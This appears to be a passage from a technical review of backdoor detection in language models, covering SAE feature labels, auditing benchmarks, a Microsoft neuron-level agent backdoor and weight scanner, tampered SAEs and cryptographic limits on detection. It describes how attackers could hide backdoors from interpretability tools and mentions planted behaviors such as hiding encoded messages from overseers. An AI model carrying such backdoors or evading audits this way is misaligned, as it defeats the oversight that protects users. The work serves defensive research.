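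These failures could become rarer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool is designed.

AuditBench leaves most of the important questions about multi-concept descriptions unanswered. It used one label per feature and didn't compare this with using several. Few of its behaviors resemble backdoors, and none has a fixed phrase as its trigger. The closest are the favoritism towards Anthropic researchers and a model that hides encoded messages in its output only when it believes it is producing training data. Every model had a planted behavior, and the agent had this information. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty, whereas in an audit of an unknown model those guesses would be false alarms.

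### Hidden behaviors that depend on the context

Two later studies used behaviors that work more like triggers. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases. The models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, chose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or chose a low dose if the patient was Asian. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. It first saw ten answers affected by the bias, and could then question the model and use tools such as SAE labels.

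Wang and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of the AuditBench tool by relabeling the features from clinical text and ensuring that the prompts in the ten examples included the patient's group. For the race bias, SAE labels, steering towards honesty and a method that reads likely words from the activations all improved the auditor's score. For the age bias, steering lowered the score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without these tools, the auditor scored higher when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Better labels can therefore help, but the benefit depended on the bias even when the auditor had the right text.

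Whether an auditor would notice the telling label also depends on how someone planted the behavior. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to favor Italian dishes when discussing food, to bring up submarines when discussing the military, or to believe false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each behavior was about equally strong under all seven. On unrelated prompts, the behaviors appeared only 0.14% of the time on average.

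SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. Results from other tools varied widely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given the difference between a trained model and its original, these oracles pointed to the right behavior in 41.1% of cases on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers mixed the behavior into the model's ordinary preference training instead of adding it afterwards. It was 16.3% for models that learned the behavior only by imitating another model's answers.

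That is a problem for an auditor who faces poisoned pretraining data, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors introduced earlier in training to be harder to detect, though they didn't test pretraining. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the poor result for SAEs could partly reflect the particular SAEs they used.

### Searching from the payload to a short list of labels

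An auditor who knows the payload doesn't have to read every label. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a post from August 2025, Qin and colleagues used the payload to pick out a handful of features and read only those labels. Their simplest method takes prompts without the trigger and computes how the model's activations would have to change to make the payload more likely. Averaged over tokens and prompts, this gives a gradient g. Each feature j then gets the score

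aⱼ = dⱼ · g,

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. A feature scores high if a small push along its direction would strongly affect the likelihood of the payload.

A more expensive method searches for a small set of features that produce the payload together. It minimizes

L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁,

where v lists how much to add of each feature, D converts this list into a change in the activations, and L is low when the changed model produces the payload. The second term keeps most entries of v at zero, so that only a few labels need reading.

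The researchers tried both methods on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and its two highest-scoring features had labels about fruit and harvests. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The simple method found only snow with neutral prompts, but also found fruit with prompts about snow. The more compute-intensive method put both among its top three features at once.

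In a blind test of the third backdoor, one researcher planted it and another, who knew only the payload, searched for the trigger. The search produced eight features, whose labels included astrological signs, divine guidance, personal relationships, medical conditions, email, and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes, checked which sets produced the payload, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Most of the eight labels were irrelevant, but eight themes make only 28 pairs, which is few enough to test them all.

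This is the clearest case of someone finding an unknown trigger by reading feature labels, and Qin and colleagues call it weak evidence. All three payloads hinted at their triggers. The fruit model, for example, replied in full that it wouldn't answer because it didn't like fruit. The search still worked when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer", but the model had learned the full reply. A reader of the post asked whether the method would work on a model trained to give only the short reply.

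Both methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the researchers looked for a feature about peanuts. They got labels about food safety and gluten, but also about thunderstorms and programming errors. In another test, they gave the unmodified Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, and looked for a feature about Mars. Only one of the three layers they tried had one in its top ten, labelled "references to Martian minerals and geological processes". The other nine labels included punishment, clothing and garbage.

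Extra labels might have helped here. A feature labeled "food safety and dietary restrictions" could easily respond to nut allergies too, and a fuller description might have mentioned them. Qin and colleagues didn't check this, but they suggest reading the texts that most activate a feature instead of relying on its label. It is also possible that no small set of features represents these triggers, in which case more labels wouldn't help.

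### Behavior that nobody planted

A weakness of most of these tests is that the researchers planted the behavior by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on odd behavior that models had picked up by themselves. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

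The researchers collected 1,294 claims from many such experiments. Each claim was that a certain edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behavior. A second model read Gemma's conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The SAE tool returned the labels of the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per call, so the model could see at most 2,400 labels per claim. The natural-language autoencoder, another tool, described an activation in free text. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

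| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With SAE labels | With an activation oracle | With free-text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus with the SAE tool returning labels for 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call, and the AUC always stayed within 0.005 of the result without the tool. A strong model can evidently handle labels for more tokens, but the extra labels didn't help it. The test did not vary the number of labels per feature.

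An accurate description can also mislead. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The free-text descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The model making the prediction therefore wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer. The description tools usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims where the prompt edit did matter, the free-text descriptions stated the connection in three.

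Karvonen and colleagues warn that success on narrowly fine-tuned models may not carry over to natural behavior. In a fine-tuned model, an investigator can often look for an active concept that is unrelated to the prompt. Natural behavior usually has an ordinary cause in the prompt, so nothing stands out. The warning applies less to backdoors, because someone plants them, often by fine-tuning. But a backdoor that is inactive without its trigger may not produce an unrelated concept on ordinary prompts, and once the trigger is in the prompt, a concept related to the trigger no longer looks out of place.

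They also question whether tools are needed to generate hypotheses. They took four published cases in which free-text descriptions had revealed the cause of a strange behavior, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from the behavior alone. The first three guesses included the right answer at least 60% of the time in every case. An auditor could ask a language model for 100 likely triggers, and the list would probably include the current year, politicians and claims to work at an AI company. Labels help most when the trigger is something nobody would guess, such as "copper lantern Tuesday", but the probing corpus is also least likely to contain such a phrase.

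### When five labels beat one

Whether extra labels help overall depends on how many leads the auditor can follow up. Suppose an auditor has time to check 50, chosen at random from the flagged labels. With one label per feature there are about 34 leads, so the auditor checks them all and succeeds whenever a label names the trigger. With five labels per feature there are about 165 leads, and the auditor checks 30% of them. Five labels are better only if they name the trigger more than 3.3 times as often as one label does. If a single label names it 10% of the time, five labels would have to name it at least 33% of the time. An auditor who can check all 165 leads benefits from any increase in how often the labels name the trigger.

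Automatic testing and stronger AI investigators both let an auditor check more leads, which favors using five labels. The results for Claude Haiku in AuditBench and for Gemini in the prediction test are reasons not to rely on an investigator to ignore the noise in a long, unfiltered list.

The order in which an auditor works may matter more than the number of labels. If the auditor first narrows the search to a few features, using a known payload or a clean reference model, extra labels add almost no work. Five labels for each of the eight features in the astrology test would have made a list of 40, which a person can read in two minutes.

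## What deliberate concealment does to feature descriptions

Researchers built most of the backdoors in published tests without trying to hide them from interpretability tools. A real attacker may expect an auditor to label the model's features. The attacker could then keep the features that carry the backdoor almost inactive on ordinary text, or change their effects while their activations still look normal. The attacker could also tamper with the inspection tool. Writing more labels per feature solves none of these problems, but defenders have other options.

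### Features with nothing to describe

In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a backdoor in an AI agent can sit in fewer than ten neurons whose activations stay close to zero on ordinary text. One 8-billion-parameter model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of more than 2,000 ordinary ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen the technique used in a real attack.

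PRISM's labels for such a neuron would be worthless. All 1,000 sampled excerpts would have activations near zero, so the five labels would describe whatever tiny differences put those excerpts at the top. The labels would score badly, but that wouldn't look suspicious, because most of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL also scored badly. The neuron's inactivity wouldn't look suspicious either, because clean models also have neurons that hardly ever fire.

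The model's other features wouldn't help reveal the backdoor. All other weights keep their original values, so a repository name that serves as the trigger activates earlier features just as it would in the clean model. The two models' activations on ordinary text would also be almost identical.

### Scanning the weights

The backdoor does leave a trace in the weights, which an auditor can read without running any text. To test this, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited versions of three models and 103 clean public models. Their scanner computes five measures from the neurons in one layer. Some capture how unusual the size of a neuron's weights is for that layer, and another captures how closely the neuron's effect matches a single output token. The scanner combines the measures into a probability that someone has edited the model:

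p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ))).

Here zᵢ are the standardized measures, and b and the weights wᵢ were fitted on 151 training models. On the other 66 models, with a cutoff of 0.5, the scanner had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7%.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to audit every model. The auditors had up to two hours per model and could read the weights and run the model, but got no hints about the trigger, payload or location of the edit.

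| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, all five measures | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Scanner, match with an output token only | 27 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |

The AI auditors raised fewer false alarms, but neither could reliably rule out an edit. Opus called 47 of the edited models clean, so when it calls a model clean, the odds that the model was edited fall by only a little more than half. Astra never called an edited model clean, but it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models.

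An auditor could run the scanner first and give Astra only the models the scanner flags. If the scanner's and Astra's errors were independent, which is optimistic, this would catch about two thirds of edited models and raise about one false alarm per 1,000 clean models.

These rates are uncertain. With only 31 clean models in the test, the scanner's actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. All the edited models were made by applying one family of edits to the same three base models, and variants of those models were in the training set. The scanner might miss a different kind of edit, or the same kind from an attacker who had adapted to the scanner.

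Feature descriptions become more useful once a scanner has flagged a model. The scanner scores individual neurons, so an auditor can label the most suspicious ones by their effect on the output. A neuron's match with an output token was enough by itself to flag 27 of 35 edited models. Although this match is a numerical score rather than a label, the result suggests that such a label for the right neuron would often reveal part of the payload.

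### Normal activations, changed effects

A feature can also keep its usual activations while its effect on the model changes. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can be altered without changing its feature activations, and therefore without changing labels based on inputs. They suggest signing files, making training reproducible, comparing the SAE with a trusted one, and testing the model with the SAE in place, but they did not evaluate any of these defenses.

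An auditor who trains the SAE avoids the risk of downloading a tampered one, but has to pay for the training. The new SAE may also lack a trigger feature if its training text doesn't contain the trigger, as happened with some of the SAEs for Gaperon. A cheaper check is to label each feature twice, once by what activates it and once by its effect. If the first label is "French text" and the second is about download commands, the feature deserves a closer look. This check would raise false alarms, because many harmless features have effects that don't obviously match their inputs.

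Some experimental evidence supports checking effects. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that doesn't depend on activation patterns. It perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones on a language model whose backdoor was designed to evade activation-based detectors. But the detector flags triggered inputs and doesn't write labels, so the result supports effect-based checks in general more than effect-based labels.

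### What the proofs rule out

In some settings, cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honestly trained model h with a backdoored model h̃. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

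An output of 1 means A flags the model. The function negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter n grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially.

PRISM followed by a language model that reads its labels is an efficient algorithm. If a backdoor meets this definition even for someone with the full weights, this algorithm would therefore flag h and h̃ almost equally often, whether PRISM wrote one label per feature or five hundred.

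What the proofs cover depends heavily on how much access the auditor has. If the auditor can only send queries, the result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. If the auditor has the full weights, the result applies only to two simple kinds of network built on random features, neither of which resembles a modern language model, and it assumes that certain lattice or graph problems are hard.

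*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a limit on backdoor detection that holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. The proof covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The total variation distance between the backdoored and honest networks is then about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n were 10,000 times m, the distance would be about 0.01, and the best possible test would tell the two apart 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

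Detection fails in this case because the honest network has the same weakness as the backdoored one. Both contain pairs of distant inputs with almost identical outputs, and only the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them efficiently. A sleeper agent is very different because it runs an attacker's command when triggered, and an honest model contains no such command.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs so that two with the same behavior look alike. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical and point out that even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. An auditor could refuse any model that contains one, because ordinary training doesn't require it.

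Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about the attacker, unless there are very few possible inputs. They stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. An auditor who relies on feature descriptions assumes that some feature responds to the trigger in a way that words can capture.

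*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives worst-case limits for finding rare triggers from a model's answers alone. Basic probability explains much of the difficulty. If a trigger occurs in a share ε of inputs, N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, so a 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 3/ε tests. For a phrase found in one excerpt per 500,000, that means testing about 1.5 million excerpts.

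### Why ordinary backdoors may still be detectable

Flagging a triggered input is easier than flagging a model, because the defender has the trigger to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
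3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

An efficient defender can win with high probability if the functions come from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples and ε is small enough. For general circuits, no efficient defense exists if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Their positive results don't guarantee a defense in practice, since real attackers choose their triggers instead of picking them at random.

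They also give an example relevant to inspecting features one at a time. Two logical formulas over n yes-or-no inputs disagree on exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, which is the trigger. In the backdoored formula, each gate receives every possible pattern of values on at least one in eight of the formula's inputs, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. This is a reason to inspect both a language model's neurons and its SAE features, because a backdoor that looks ordinary in one could stand out in the other.

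The most encouraging theoretical result for defenders concerns backdoors planted through poisoned training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) assumes that the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, as in most published attacks on language models. Training is then a way to learn the rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately as the original training did. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

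Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this account. For a backdoor triggered by writing style, the attacker's model followed the rule with 0.79 accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 0.80 accuracy. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both accuracies stayed at about 0.5, which is chance.

The proof doesn't include a way to get examples of the trigger, though feature labels might help with that. In one experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to suggest inputs, then labeled each input by whether the backdoored model produced the known payload. When the trigger was one string or a combination of two, these labels worked as well as the true ones. Combinations of three to eight strings took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 without succeeding. An auditor could use feature labels to suggest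 inputs in the same way, and the feature labels would only have to be close enough to the trigger that some of the inputs activate the backdoor.

Kaneko's proof doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, but some such edits can still be detected. The scanner found most of those in the Microsoft study.

### Private text and a known origin

An attacker who knows which text an auditor will use can check beforehand whether the resulting labels look harmless. Keeping the probing corpus private prevents this. Building the corpus from the auditor's own records also makes sense, since some triggers are meant to identify a target. Zeng and colleagues give the examples of a repository named in a user's request and a host name returned by a tool. Both would be in the target company's logs but are unlikely to occur in C4.

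If the private text does contain the trigger, a neuron that almost nothing else activates becomes easy to describe. A list of its top-activating examples would begin with the trigger, and one label would be enough. PRISM could still skip a rare example at the top because it spreads its samples across activation levels.

If the original model is available, comparing weights requires no probing text. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every model file with its declared base model before use and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to cause large changes in a few places. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The Microsoft scanner and AI auditors had no original model to compare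 against, so their results don't show how much a comparison would help.

A cryptographic signature can confirm who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed model can still have a backdoor, for instance from poisoned pretraining data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger option: having the provider prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers. This could work when a customer only rents computing power, but it is much harder when the provider also designs the training.

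Microsoft also advises companies to limit what an agent can do by running its code in isolation, restricting its network access and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The payload of the backdoors in Microsoft's study is a command, so these precautions could prevent harm even if the auditor never finds the trigger.
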